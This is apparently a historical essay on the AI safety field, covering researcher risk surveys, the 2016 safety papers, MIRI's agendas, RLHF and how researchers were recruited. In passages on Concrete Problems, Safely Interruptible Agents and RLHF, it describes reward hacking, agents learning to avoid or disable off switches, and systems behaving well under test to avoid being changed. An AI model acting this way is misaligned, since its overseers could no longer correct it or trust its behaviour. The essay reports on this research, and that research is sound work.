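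Many of the questions were about "high-level machine intelligence", which the team defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents divided 100% probability among five ways such machines could affect humanity in the long run. The median answers were 20% for an extremely good outcome, 25% for a good one, 20% for a neutral one, 10% for a bad one and 5% for an "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" one. These add up to only 80% because each median was taken separately.

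Respondents also read a passage in which Russell argued that if a system optimises *n* variables and its objective depends on only some of them, it will often set the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those others, the result may be terrible even though the machine has done exactly what it was told. The team then asked whether this argument pointed to an important problem, and how that problem compared with others in the field. The table combines neighbouring answers on each five-point scale.

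| Question | Lower | Middle | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Russell's problem important? | 30% no | 31% moderately | 39% important or among the most important |
| How valuable is work on it now? | 63% less than on other problems | 28% the same | 8% more |
| How hard is it? | 26% easier than other problems | 42% the same | 33% harder |
| How much should society prioritise AI safety research? | 11% less than now | 41% about the same | 47% more |

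Seventy percent of respondents agreed that Russell had identified a problem that was at least moderately important, and only 11% said it was not a real problem. Yet nearly two-thirds thought that working on it now was less valuable than working on something else. These answers closely match the reactions of the polite strangers Krueger met at conferences, and they are the best evidence that most researchers considered the question premature rather than absurd. Respondents were more skeptical of the intelligence explosion argument, which half rated unlikely to be broadly correct and 29% rated likely.

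The support for safety research is harder to interpret. Grace and colleagues defined safety research as research on minimising the potential risks of AI, as opposed to making it more capable. Answering "more" is therefore not evidence of worry about superintelligence, just as signing the open letter is not.

The people who replied were also somewhat more junior than a sample of those who did not. They had spent an average of 8.6 years in the field, compared with 11.1, and had fewer citations. Seniority made no clear difference to forecasts of when machines would outperform people, but the paper has no similar check for the answers on risk. Three of the five authors worked at FHI, and FHI, FLI and the Open Philanthropy Project supported the study. The sponsors could not have controlled the 352 respondents' answers, but a team with other interests might have asked different questions.

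### Etzioni's poll and the reply

Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, distrusted the expert survey that Bostrom had used in *Superintelligence*. Müller and Bostrom had given the survey to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, and reported the results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Etzioni objected that the groups included the audience of a conference on the philosophy of AI and members of the Greek AI association. He wrote instead to 193 Fellows of AAAI, whom the society elects for distinguished careers. Of these, 80 replied (41%), a much higher response rate than Grace and colleagues achieved.

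In a one-question poll, Etzioni quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when it would arrive. No respondents chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. Etzioni added the last two together and concluded that 92.5% considered superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon. *MIT Technology Review* published his article on 20 September 2016 under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity".

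He had not asked the Fellows whether it was a threat. Russell and Allan Dafoe, one of Grace's co-authors, made this objection in the same magazine in November, in "Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence". They argued that a danger can be serious without being close, and that people may need a long time to prepare for it. Russell was an AAAI Fellow and had answered "more than 25 years".

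The two sets of answers hardly conflict. Grace and colleagues' respondents, taken together, gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task within 45 years. A researcher who held that view and gave an extremely bad outcome the median probability of 5% would have chosen "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll. Etzioni would have counted this researcher among the experts who see no threat, while Dafoe and Russell could have counted them among those who take extinction seriously. But the quarter of Etzioni's eminent respondents who answered "never" rejected the possibility of such machines outright.

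Wording also made a large difference within the 2016 survey. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, respondents put the date for a 50% chance 45 years away. A subset who were asked about every *occupation* instead put it 122 years away. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the date for occupations should have been no later than the date for tasks.

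### The Stanford and White House reports

Two widely read reports in the autumn of 2016 took much the same view as the typical survey respondent. The first came from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a project at Stanford University that convenes a panel of experts every few years. Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, chaired its first panel, and Etzioni was a member. The panel considered how AI might change a typical North American city by 2030. It found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind", because nobody had built a machine with lasting goals and intentions of its own or was likely to do so soon. This finding was limited to imminent threats, and a panel that looked 14 years ahead could say little about dangers that even Russell expected later.

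In October, the White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, written by a committee of the National Science and Technology Council. The committee accepted what it took to be the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI was at least decades away. It concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence should have little impact on current policy, because the government should do almost the same things whether or not those concerns were justified. In either case, the committee argued, the government should address the safety, security and privacy problems that existing systems already posed, and fund research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.

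This position was convenient, and whether it was right depends on how much near-term work helps with later systems. A method for testing self-driving cars might be useless on a machine that behaves well during tests to avoid being changed. But the committee had accepted, on behalf of the American government, that somebody should study the long-term problem.

### The same questions from 2022 to 2024

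Grace has repeated the survey three times at AI Impacts. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, gives the results of the latest round.

| Year of survey | Respondents | 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task | Median probability of the worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% |
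| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 10% |

The last column combines answers to two questions. The 2016 and 2022 figures are for an "extremely bad" long-run effect, with extinction given as the example. The later figures come from a question about how likely AI progress was to cause extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

The first two rounds can be compared most reliably because, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), almost all the questions were identical and the respondents had again published at the same two conferences. The typical view of the worst outcome did not change in the six years between them. A separate follow-up in 2019, which Baobao Zhang and others reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), worded many questions differently and got a median of 2% for a similar outcome.

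The share of respondents who wanted society to give safety research more priority rose from just under half in 2016 to 69% in 2022, according to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), and reached 72% in 2024. Nearly all of the increase had happened by the summer of 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The change in expected dates came later and more suddenly, with a jump of 12 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

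The 2023 survey drew on authors from six venues instead of two and attracted far more press coverage. Its extinction question had a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among 1,321 people, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean was higher because a minority gave very high numbers. Newspapers reported that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized the survey. The headlines were misleading because 5% was the median of a very wide range of answers, and the question covered disempowerment as well as extinction. Grace replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods that critics had underestimated how robust the methods were, perhaps because she had described them too briefly.

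*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may also over-represent researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. These researchers would expect powerful AI sooner, but it is less clear whether they would fear it more.

AI Impacts sent invitations for the latest round to 19,874 addresses in December 2024. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that 2,052 people replied, about 10%, and that 1,580 remained after the team removed those it had invited by mistake. Across three versions of the extinction question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

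Opinion probably became somewhat more pessimistic, but the doubling of the median from 5% to 10% exaggerates the change. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so the median jumps from one to the next. Only 51% of respondents answered 10% or above, so a slightly different sample could have produced a lower median. The mean on the general version of the question rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. The response rate was also half that of 2016, and small changes could easily come from who chose to reply.

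When respondents were asked about the next thirty years, 83% saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in AI making it easier to spread false information and 77% in the manipulation of public opinion, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. They also disagreed about how fast AI should develop over the next five years. Portfolio reports that 34% would be most optimistic about a faster pace, 34% about a slower one, and 29% about the current one.

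In another recent survey, more than 4,000 AI researchers were asked an open question about their concerns, and just 3% named existential risk as their main one, according to Portfolio. The two results do not strictly conflict, because a person can think extinction is 10% likely and still worry more about something more immediate. But anyone who believed in a one-in-ten chance of extinction would presumably worry about it a good deal. Some respondents may have given a number only because they were asked for one, and thought little about it before or since.

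The answer also depends on who is asked. Before a public event at Harvard on existential risk from AI, the organisers asked the audience an adapted version of the extinction question. The mean answer among this self-selected group was 50.5%.

The technology site Cybernews ran a newer poll of 103 AI researchers in October 2026. Alliancy reports in *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* that more than four in ten put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this century at 10% or more. Nearly 40% wanted to slow down the most powerful models, and another 15.7% wanted a temporary halt. The largest group, 37.9%, named malicious use by people as the main danger of the next ten years. The sample is too small to settle whether opinion has shifted since 2024.

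### Researchers inside the AI companies

Staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented in the AI Impacts surveys, because these companies publish less and less at the venues from which the surveys draw their participants. The little evidence about them suggests that they are more worried than academics, or at least more convinced that change will be fast. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, although academics were more sceptical than company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. In 2016, half of the surveyed researchers had rated the intelligence explosion argument unlikely. Krueger, who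 helped run the 2025 interviews, is also the researcher who argued with Bengio in Montreal, and a selected group of 25 cannot show how far opinion has moved since 2016.

Palisade Research, a non-profit concerned with dangerous AI, has published filmed interviews with twelve current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda of DeepMind put it at 10% or more, which he called absurdly high. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts and admits that safety staff are over-represented.

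### Who changed their minds

Bengio and Hinton both reversed their public positions in 2023. Hinton left Google that May to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He said he had long thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. Later that month both men signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, which called for making it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Unlike the open letter of 2015, the statement named extinction, so signing it meant much more. Krueger, who says the statement was his initiative, wrote in 2026 that his old supervisor had become an ardent advocate of addressing such risks.

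At the end of 2024 Hinton put the chance of AI causing human extinction within thirty years at 10% to 20%. Researchers in that December's survey gave similar estimates, with a median of 10% and a mean of 18%, although their question had no deadline and included disempowerment. By then Hinton's view was well within the normal range of opinion in his field, at least as measured by surveys. LeCun did not sign the 2023 statement, and in 2024 he told the *Wall Street Journal* that talk of AI threatening humanity's existence was "complete B.S."

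People who were already worried about AI have become more so. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (November 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, who attended the Puerto Rico conference as a doctoral student and is now on OpenAI's board. Speaking for himself, he saw a reasonable chance that, within six months, a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. Most people who fear such outcomes expect them to be years away rather than months, and Mother Jones describes many of their premises as "hotly contested". AI Impacts last surveyed the wider field in December 2024, so there is no comparable measure of whether other researchers have also become more worried.

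## Papers, research agendas and workshops

Most of the researchers surveyed in 2016 thought Russell's problem was real but less valuable to work on than other problems. They may have had little idea what such work would involve. The best-known text on the subject was a philosophy book, and much of MIRI's research was about ideal reasoners that nobody could build or test. In June 2016, however, researchers at Google, DeepMind, OpenAI and Berkeley released three papers that looked like ordinary machine learning. Two workshops that month also brought safety questions to mainstream computer scientists.

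### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), the best known of the three papers, listed five problems that its authors considered ready for experiments. Most of the authors built AI systems for a living. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, John Schulman at OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford and Paul Christiano at Berkeley. None gave MIRI or FHI as an affiliation, though they thanked people from both for helpful discussions.

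"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" dealt with accidents, which it defined as unintended harm from badly designed AI systems. This definition excluded deliberate misuse. The paper also set aside privacy, fairness and the effects on jobs, though it supported research on all three. It argued that people could discuss accidents without bringing up superintelligence, and that bringing it up could make the discussion needlessly speculative. Its survey of related work placed MIRI and FHI in a "futurist community" that had not focused much on modern machine learning.

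"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses a robot that cleans an office as its running example. The robot is trained by reinforcement learning, so it tries things out and gradually learns to do whatever earns the most reward. The reward is a number, and the designer has to write the formula that calculates it.

The first of the five problems is side effects. Suppose a robot earns reward for moving a box across the room and a vase stands in the way. The robot will probably knock the vase over, because its reward doesn't depend on the vase. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but nobody can list everything else in an office that the robot might break. Amodei and colleagues considered penalising every change to the room, and explained why simple versions of this fail. A robot that tries to keep the room unchanged will also stop people from moving things. The robot might instead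 compare the room with how it would look if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing can also cause damage, since a robot that suddenly stops acting while carrying a heavy box may drop it.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also discusses penalising a robot's power over its surroundings, using an existing measure of how precisely an agent can control what happens. By this measure, a button that cuts off the electricity to a million houses counts for a single bit, since the robot can only press it or leave it alone. The penalty might even lead the robot to smash a vase to remove the option of smashing it later.

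Reward hacking means earning the reward in a way that defeats its purpose. A robot that earns reward for seeing no mess can close its eyes. If its designer instead rewards it for using bleach, because cleaning uses up bleach, it can pour the bleach down the drain. Economists know this as Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reward hacking had already happened in an experiment where an evolutionary algorithm was supposed to design a circuit that kept time, but produced a radio that picked up the regular signal of a nearby computer. Capping the reward would not stop the first robot from closing its eyes, because it can reach the cap without cleaning anything.

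Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising a system when checking its work properly takes too much time or effort to do often. An office-cleaning robot, for example, should throw out sweet wrappers but put stray mobile phones aside. The best test of its work would be for the office's users to inspect the result for hours, but they can't do that after every training run. The robot therefore has to learn mostly from signals that are easy to check, such as visible dirt, and from a few thorough assessments. Amodei and colleagues suggested starting with Atari games, where a program would receive its true score only occasionally and have to infer it the rest of the time.

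The last two problems can arise even if the reward is right. The robot has to experiment with ways of mopping, but it should never try putting a wet mop into an electrical socket (safe exploration). Habits it learned in an office might also be dangerous on a factory floor (distributional shift). The authors wanted a system to perform well in the new place, or at least to recognise that it was performing badly. Speech recognition programs given noisy recordings or unfamiliar accents made more mistakes and were usually overconfident about them.

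Few of these ideas were new. The robot that closes its eyes makes the same sort of mistake as the vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt, and Bostrom's paperclip machine is an extreme case of side effects. Amodei and colleagues reported no experiments of their own, but they proposed some that other people could do. One was to train a program to push a block through a room full of vases, rearranged each time, to see whether it learned to avoid them without being told. In 2017 DeepMind researchers built simple test environments for several of the problems, including side effects. They scored programs on a measure that the programs could not see, which is the situation of any system whose designer has written the wrong reward.

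*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still introduces AI safety with the five problems and the cleaning robot from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), although it notes that later researchers widened the subject to include monitoring and effects on society.

### MIRI's two agendas

In 2016 MIRI added a second list of research problems to its first, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, which Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein had written about two years earlier. The first list dealt with what good reasoning and good decisions would mean for a very capable machine, such as how it should reason about a world that contains the machine itself, and how it could trust a successor more intelligent than it is. Soares and Fallenstein thought that people should understand such questions in theory before anyone had to answer them in practice. Burden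 and colleagues see this style of work, built on decision theory and probability, as part of a broader trend in AI research towards modelling systems as rational agents that maximise expected value.

The second agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Jessica Taylor, Yudkowsky and two colleagues, started from a different assumption, that advanced AI would resemble the machine learning of the day, and covered how to train such a system safely. Its topics included measuring a system's impact on its surroundings, noticing when the training examples left an instruction ambiguous, and helping people to oversee a system that knows more than they do. They overlapped heavily with the topics of *Concrete Problems*, although people at MIRI and Google Brain disagreed about how much to discuss superintelligence.

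Work on the older, mathematical agenda continued alongside the new one. MIRI's main result of 2016 was *Logical Induction*, published in September by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues at MIRI. The paper proposed a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved.

Ordinary probability theory cannot represent uncertainty about a calculation that hasn't been done. It handles uncertainty about facts in the world, such as whether a coin has landed heads, which a person can settle only by looking. Someone who wonders whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7 already has all the information needed and just hasn't done the calculation. But the laws of probability require anyone who is sure of a statement to be equally sure of everything that follows from it. The digits of pi follow from the axioms of mathematics, so a perfect reasoner who accepted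 the axioms would have to be certain of that digit already. A machine checking its successor's code would have the same kind of uncertainty as the person wondering about pi, because it could read the whole program but would not have time to work out everything the program would do.

Garrabrant and colleagues imagined a stock market in which each mathematical statement has a share worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for a statement is the price at which it will buy or sell that share. If the reasoner gives a 15% probability to each late digit of pi being a 7, a trader can sell it a share in each of these statements for 15 cents. About one in ten of the statements will turn out to be true and cost the trader a dollar, so the trader loses an average of 10 cents a share, makes an average profit of 5 cents, and can keep doing this indefinitely.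 Garrabrant and colleagues required that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy and a limit on possible losses be able to make unlimited profits like this. To meet the requirement, the reasoner has to bring its price to 10 cents, even though it still can't calculate the digits.

Garrabrant and colleagues found an algorithm that meets this requirement and proved that many other desirable properties follow from the requirement. The algorithm's probabilities become logically consistent in the limit, and it often assigns high probability to true statements long before they are proved. It also learns what its own beliefs are while avoiding the usual paradoxes of self-reference. But it uses computing resources very inefficiently, and its guarantees hold only in the long run, with weak bounds on how long that might be. The researchers called it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

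Researchers who work on logical uncertainty still regard the result highly. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls it the crown jewel of the literature on the subject. But that literature is small, and the result had no visible effect on how companies trained their systems.

### The off switch and the coffee robot

In two other papers from June 2016, researchers used the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning to solve simplified versions of problems that philosophers and MIRI had raised.

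Soares and his colleagues had shown in 2015 how hard it was to design a machine that would accept being switched off. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Laurent Orseau and Armstrong, dealt with the narrower question of how to stop a learning system from treating interruptions as part of its task. Orseau worked at DeepMind, and Armstrong listed both FHI and MIRI as affiliations.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and a full point for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when the robot is caught in the rain, a person has to shut it down and carry it in. The robot then earns nothing, so working outside earns it only half a point on average. It will therefore learn to stay indoors, although its owner would prefer it to fetch boxes. A more capable robot might learn to disable its off switch.

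Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's behaviour rather than as an event in its environment. During an interruption, the robot follows a separate set of instructions, such as "stop moving". They call a system safely interruptible if it eventually learns to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again, however often people interrupt it.

Some existing methods are already safely interruptible. Q-learning, a common one, estimates the value of an action by assuming that the program will make the best possible choice afterwards, so what a person forces it to do next doesn't affect the estimate. Another method, Sarsa, uses the choice the program really makes next, so forced choices lower the estimated value of whatever led to them. Sarsa isn't safely interruptible as it stands, but Orseau and Armstrong write that a simple change makes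 it so. They proved a similar result for an ideal learner far more powerful than any real computer, and offered it as a counterexample to the fear that a superintelligent machine would have to resist being shut down.

The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa apply only to a world with a finite number of situations, each of which the program can reach from any other, so nothing it does can be irreversible. The program must also try every action in every situation infinitely often, so it has to ignore some interruptions, though fewer and fewer over time. The interruptions are temporary, and the paper assumes that the designer has written the right reward. Even in simple worlds, the guarantee can fail when several programs learn side by side without accounting for one another's choices.

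*Safely Interruptible Agents* is about training a machine not to avoid its stop button, which is harder than installing one. Newspapers missed this when they wrote about "Google's big red button". In *Interruptibility*, MIRI's founder Yudkowsky (2017) called the paper groundbreaking and classed interruptibility as one part of the larger problem of corrigibility.

The Berkeley group worked on how to tell a machine what people want. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* had recommended inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from their behaviour. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Stuart Russell and a fourth colleague pointed out two flaws in this method.

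The method has two flaws. The first, which is easy to fix, is that a robot that watches people in the morning will infer that coffee is valuable and may want coffee for itself, when it should want the person to have it. The second is that the method assumes people act as if nobody were watching. Someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible teaches the robot less than someone who also shows it where the spare coffee is and what to do if the pot is left on the hotplate.

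Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore described the situation as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is. Both can earn more reward if the human teaches and the robot learns, though nobody has programmed either behavior.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a human who wants a mixture of paperclips and staples, and values a paperclip at 0.51 points and a staple at 0.49. She makes two items first. The robot, which starts out knowing nothing about her preferences, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If she ignores the robot, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.02 points. The robot infers that she prefers paperclips and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, her own items are worth only 1 point, but the robot infers that she values the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50.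 She gives up 0.02 points at the start and gains more than 4 overall. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that acting as an expert would alone is not always the best way to teach a robot. Designers should therefore expect people to behave differently when they are teaching a robot than when they are working alone.

They also proved that the best joint strategy is much easier to compute than in cooperative games generally, because the human's preferences are the only information the players don't share, though computing it can still be too hard for problems of realistic size. The strategy also requires the human and robot to coordinate perfectly in advance, and the human to know exactly what she wants and never change her mind. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reported a method for larger games, such as preparing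 a meal from one of several recipes, but described the field as still far from aligning a machine's values with a person's in the real world.

### The workshops of 2016

MIRI hosted the summer's first meeting at its new offices in Berkeley. It ran from 27 May to 17 June and combined talks with working groups and weekend workshops, according to MIRI's *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI (CSRBAI)*. MIRI wanted AI to be beneficial in the long run, but asked participants to focus on technical questions that already seemed tractable.

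The next workshop, Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, took place in New York on 23 June as part of ICML, a mainstream conference. ICML named six organisers: Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor of MIRI, Steinhardt and Percy Liang of Stanford, Adrian Weller of Cambridge, and Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University, who was then president of AAAI. In the call for papers, Steinhardt (2016) asked how anyone could be confident that a system that had worked well in the past would keep working with new and possibly hostile inputs, and gave self-driving cars and automated surgical assistants as examples.

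A second workshop with the same title followed at NIPS in Barcelona that December. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge co-sponsored it and says it featured 29 papers in AI safety. According to CSER, such workshops make safety part of the wider field and give researchers somewhere to publish. The organisers described the event differently. In the abstract in NeurIPS's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, they discuss reliability engineering, invite specialists in security, causal inference and human-robot interaction, and mention neither superintelligence nor extinction. Both descriptions can be true, because a method for detecting unfamiliar inputs is useful to people whether they worry about cars or extinction. But Farquhar, who counted only explicit work on existential risk, would probably have left out some of the authors. The workshop returned to ICML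 in 2017, and ICML's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* still presents it as a meeting about high-stakes applications such as self-driving cars.

The American government's workshop is even clearer evidence of how little the mainstream cared about long-term risk. The White House and Carnegie Mellon University held it on 27 and 28 June, as one of four meetings on AI that year. The audience numbered between 70 and 100 at any one time, mostly from American universities, companies and government agencies. The discussion was mainly about proving that systems in cars and hospitals were reliable. Andrew Moore, who led computer science at Carnegie Mellon, warned that a single accident could frighten the public and halt AI research. Several speakers shared this worry and saw safety partly as a way to protect AI from a public backlash.

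Eric Horvitz of Microsoft called superintelligence the elephant in the room, which amused the audience. Richard Mallah of FLI spoke about machines that acquire harmful intermediate goals, but nobody asked him about it in the panel discussion afterwards. Amodei presented *Concrete Problems* and described the dangers of superintelligence as extreme versions of accidents. He thought it was too early to work on them directly and said that anyone worried about them should start with the safety of current systems.

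Most of these details come from one participant, who attended because of the long-term question and sensed that some of the audience had dismissed Mallah as an outsider. That impression may be wrong. But the same participant warned that the notes overrepresented superintelligence as a topic, so the indifference was probably greater than they suggest.

### Learning from human preferences

The research agendas of 2016 led to at least one method that companies later used on a very large scale. Amodei and Christiano, by then both at OpenAI, worked with Jan Leike, Shane Legg and others on a version of scalable oversight. Their paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017), was a collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind, which were competitors. They wanted to train a program to do things that people can recognise but cannot easily define or demonstrate.

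Their method has three parts, which run at the same time:

1. A program acts in a game or simulation, trying to earn as much predicted reward as it can.
2. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
3. A second neural network, the reward model, learns from these choices to predict the reward for any behaviour.

The reward model gives each clip a total score, and the difference between the scores predicts which clip the person will choose. If the scores are *R*₁ and *R*₂, the chance that the person prefers the first clip is

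$$P = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}$$

If two options have equal scores, a person has a 50% chance of preferring either one, and a lead of one point raises the chance for the higher-scoring option to about 73%. Chess ratings work on the same principle. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that one answer in ten was random, because people make mistakes even when the choice is obvious.

In the experiments, a person judged less than 1% of what the program did, which took between 15 minutes and five hours. On eight simulated robotics tasks, the program did nearly as well after 700 comparisons as one trained on the true reward. Atari games were harder. After 5,500 comparisons the program had improved at most of the seven games, but it never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. At the driving game Enduro it did better than a program trained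 on the real score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car, while the score only increases when a car is overtaken.

The method was mainly meant to teach behaviour for which nobody had written a reward. With 900 comparisons, in less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright. The result is striking, but the researchers made these comparisons themselves and could judge success only from videos. In other experiments they mostly used contractors who knew nothing about the method, but they ran each robotics task with human feedback only once. They also found reward hacking. When they collected all the comparisons at the start rather than throughout training, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies.

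Christiano and colleagues described their work as a special case of the Berkeley group's game in which the human can only state preferences. They also kept the cost low, estimating that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the American minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing.

OpenAI later applied the same idea to language models, programs that produce text by predicting the next word. People compare two answers instead of two video clips, a reward model learns from their choices, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI published a version for summarising in 2020 and one for following instructions in early 2022, and used the method to train ChatGPT, released that November. The method became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

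Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best argument that safety research in 2016 and 2017 was not premature. The argument is limited, because RLHF also made chatbots much more useful and so helped to sell them, and nobody can say how soon someone else would have invented it. RLHF also leaves much of the oversight problem unsolved. People can judge a backflip at a glance, but they may prefer a convincing wrong answer to a correct one, and the reward model will learn that preference too.

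### Counting the papers

Several researchers have tried to measure the field through its publications. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, searched three academic databases for papers published between 1985 and 2019. They reported a significant increase in research since 2015, with interpretability and explainable AI contributing most. They found hardly any work on AI policy before 2018, and interruptibility and reward hacking still got little attention.

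These findings use a much broader definition of the field than Farquhar's count did. One search covered any paper containing both "artificial intelligence" and either "interpretable" or "interpretability". Among technical papers, the leading journal was *Expert Systems with Applications*, with 249 articles, followed by *IEEE Access* with 237. "Decision trees" was a keyword 1,017 times and "fuzzy systems" 929 times, though neither had much to do with the concerns of MIRI or FHI, or with *Concrete Problems*. Juric and colleagues adjusted their searches until about 90% of the results they sampled were relevant, but they judged relevance by this broad definition. They classified papers that mentioned existential risk and AI under AI ethics.

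The searches could also miss the papers that mattered most to the small field. The table compares the titles and abstracts of five papers from 2016 and 2017 with the most relevant search for each.

| Paper | Most relevant search | Missing from title and abstract |
|---|---|---|
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | "AI safety" or "safe AI" | Nothing |
| *Safely Interruptible Agents* | "AI" and "risk", with "interruptibility" or "corrigibility" | "AI", "risk" |
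| *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | "artificial" and "ethics", with "value alignment" or "alignment problem" | "artificial", "ethics" |
| *Logical Induction* | "AI safety" or "safe AI" | Both phrases |
| *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* | "AI safety" or "safe AI" | Both phrases |

Only one of the five matches. Juric and colleagues may have caught some of the others, because they ran most of their searches on all fields of a record. But as the table shows, a keyword count can easily include a paper on fuzzy systems and leave out the one that led to ChatGPT. Safety research became harder to find by keyword as it came to look more like ordinary machine learning.

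Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel avoided this problem in their TAI Safety Bibliographic Database, released in 2020. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. They selected works by hand if their purpose was to make such systems safe, and included some writing that had appeared only on the web. This method is closer to Farquhar's rule for organisations, but somebody has to judge each author's motives, so two compilers could easily produce different lists.

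*AI Safety for Everyone*, a 2025 review, found that publications per year had been growing since 2016, and attributed this partly to the spread of deep learning. *Concrete Problems* and the workshops also date from the summer of 2016, but they did not necessarily cause the growth. Machine learning as a whole was growing quickly, and some researchers may have begun to call their existing work AI safety.

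A good deal of the field's work never reached a journal. Juric and colleagues note that many ideas appeared only in preprints, blog posts or blog comments, which made them harder to share and made it more likely that researchers would reinvent them. MIRI had by then decided not to publish most of its research, for security reasons, so publication counts cannot measure how much research it did.

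## How students and researchers were recruited and trained

The papers of June 2016 gave students problems to work on, but hardly any university had someone to supervise them. Most full-time technical researchers worked at MIRI or at companies, neither of which awards doctorates. David Krueger told Transformer, for its article *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, that most academics wrote alignment off as "very fringe" until quite recently. Newcomers therefore had to piece together their training from several sources. They got the ideas from the internet and usually learned the technical skills from a professor who worked on something else. With luck, one of the few people in the field would take them on for a few months.

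### The usual steps

Most people started by reading, often while still at school. Richard Ngo, who later worked at OpenAI, said on the podcast Manifold that he became interested in AI in high school through LessWrong and similar sites. Yudkowsky had also written *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a very long fan fiction in which Harry investigates magic like a scientist. According to Transformer, many of the field's most prominent researchers credit his writing, including the Harry Potter story, with their decision to join.

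Others started by reading *Superintelligence*. Someone gave Marius Hobbhahn a copy in his first week at university in 2015. He studied cognitive science and computer science, then took a master's degree and began a doctorate in machine learning to prepare for work on AI safety. He first did research on the subject in 2022.

The charity 80,000 Hours, which effective altruists founded in Oxford in 2011, gave career advice online and in individual calls. Neel Nanda had such a call in his second year at Cambridge, around 2018 or 2019, when he expected to go into finance and found AI safety weird and vague. By his own account, the adviser convinced him that he could look into the field without committing his life to it, and put him in touch with people working in it. He already knew some of them but had never thought to write to them. Researchers also gave advice, including Owain Evans of the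 Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), who spoke on careers in AI safety at an effective altruism conference in London in 2017.

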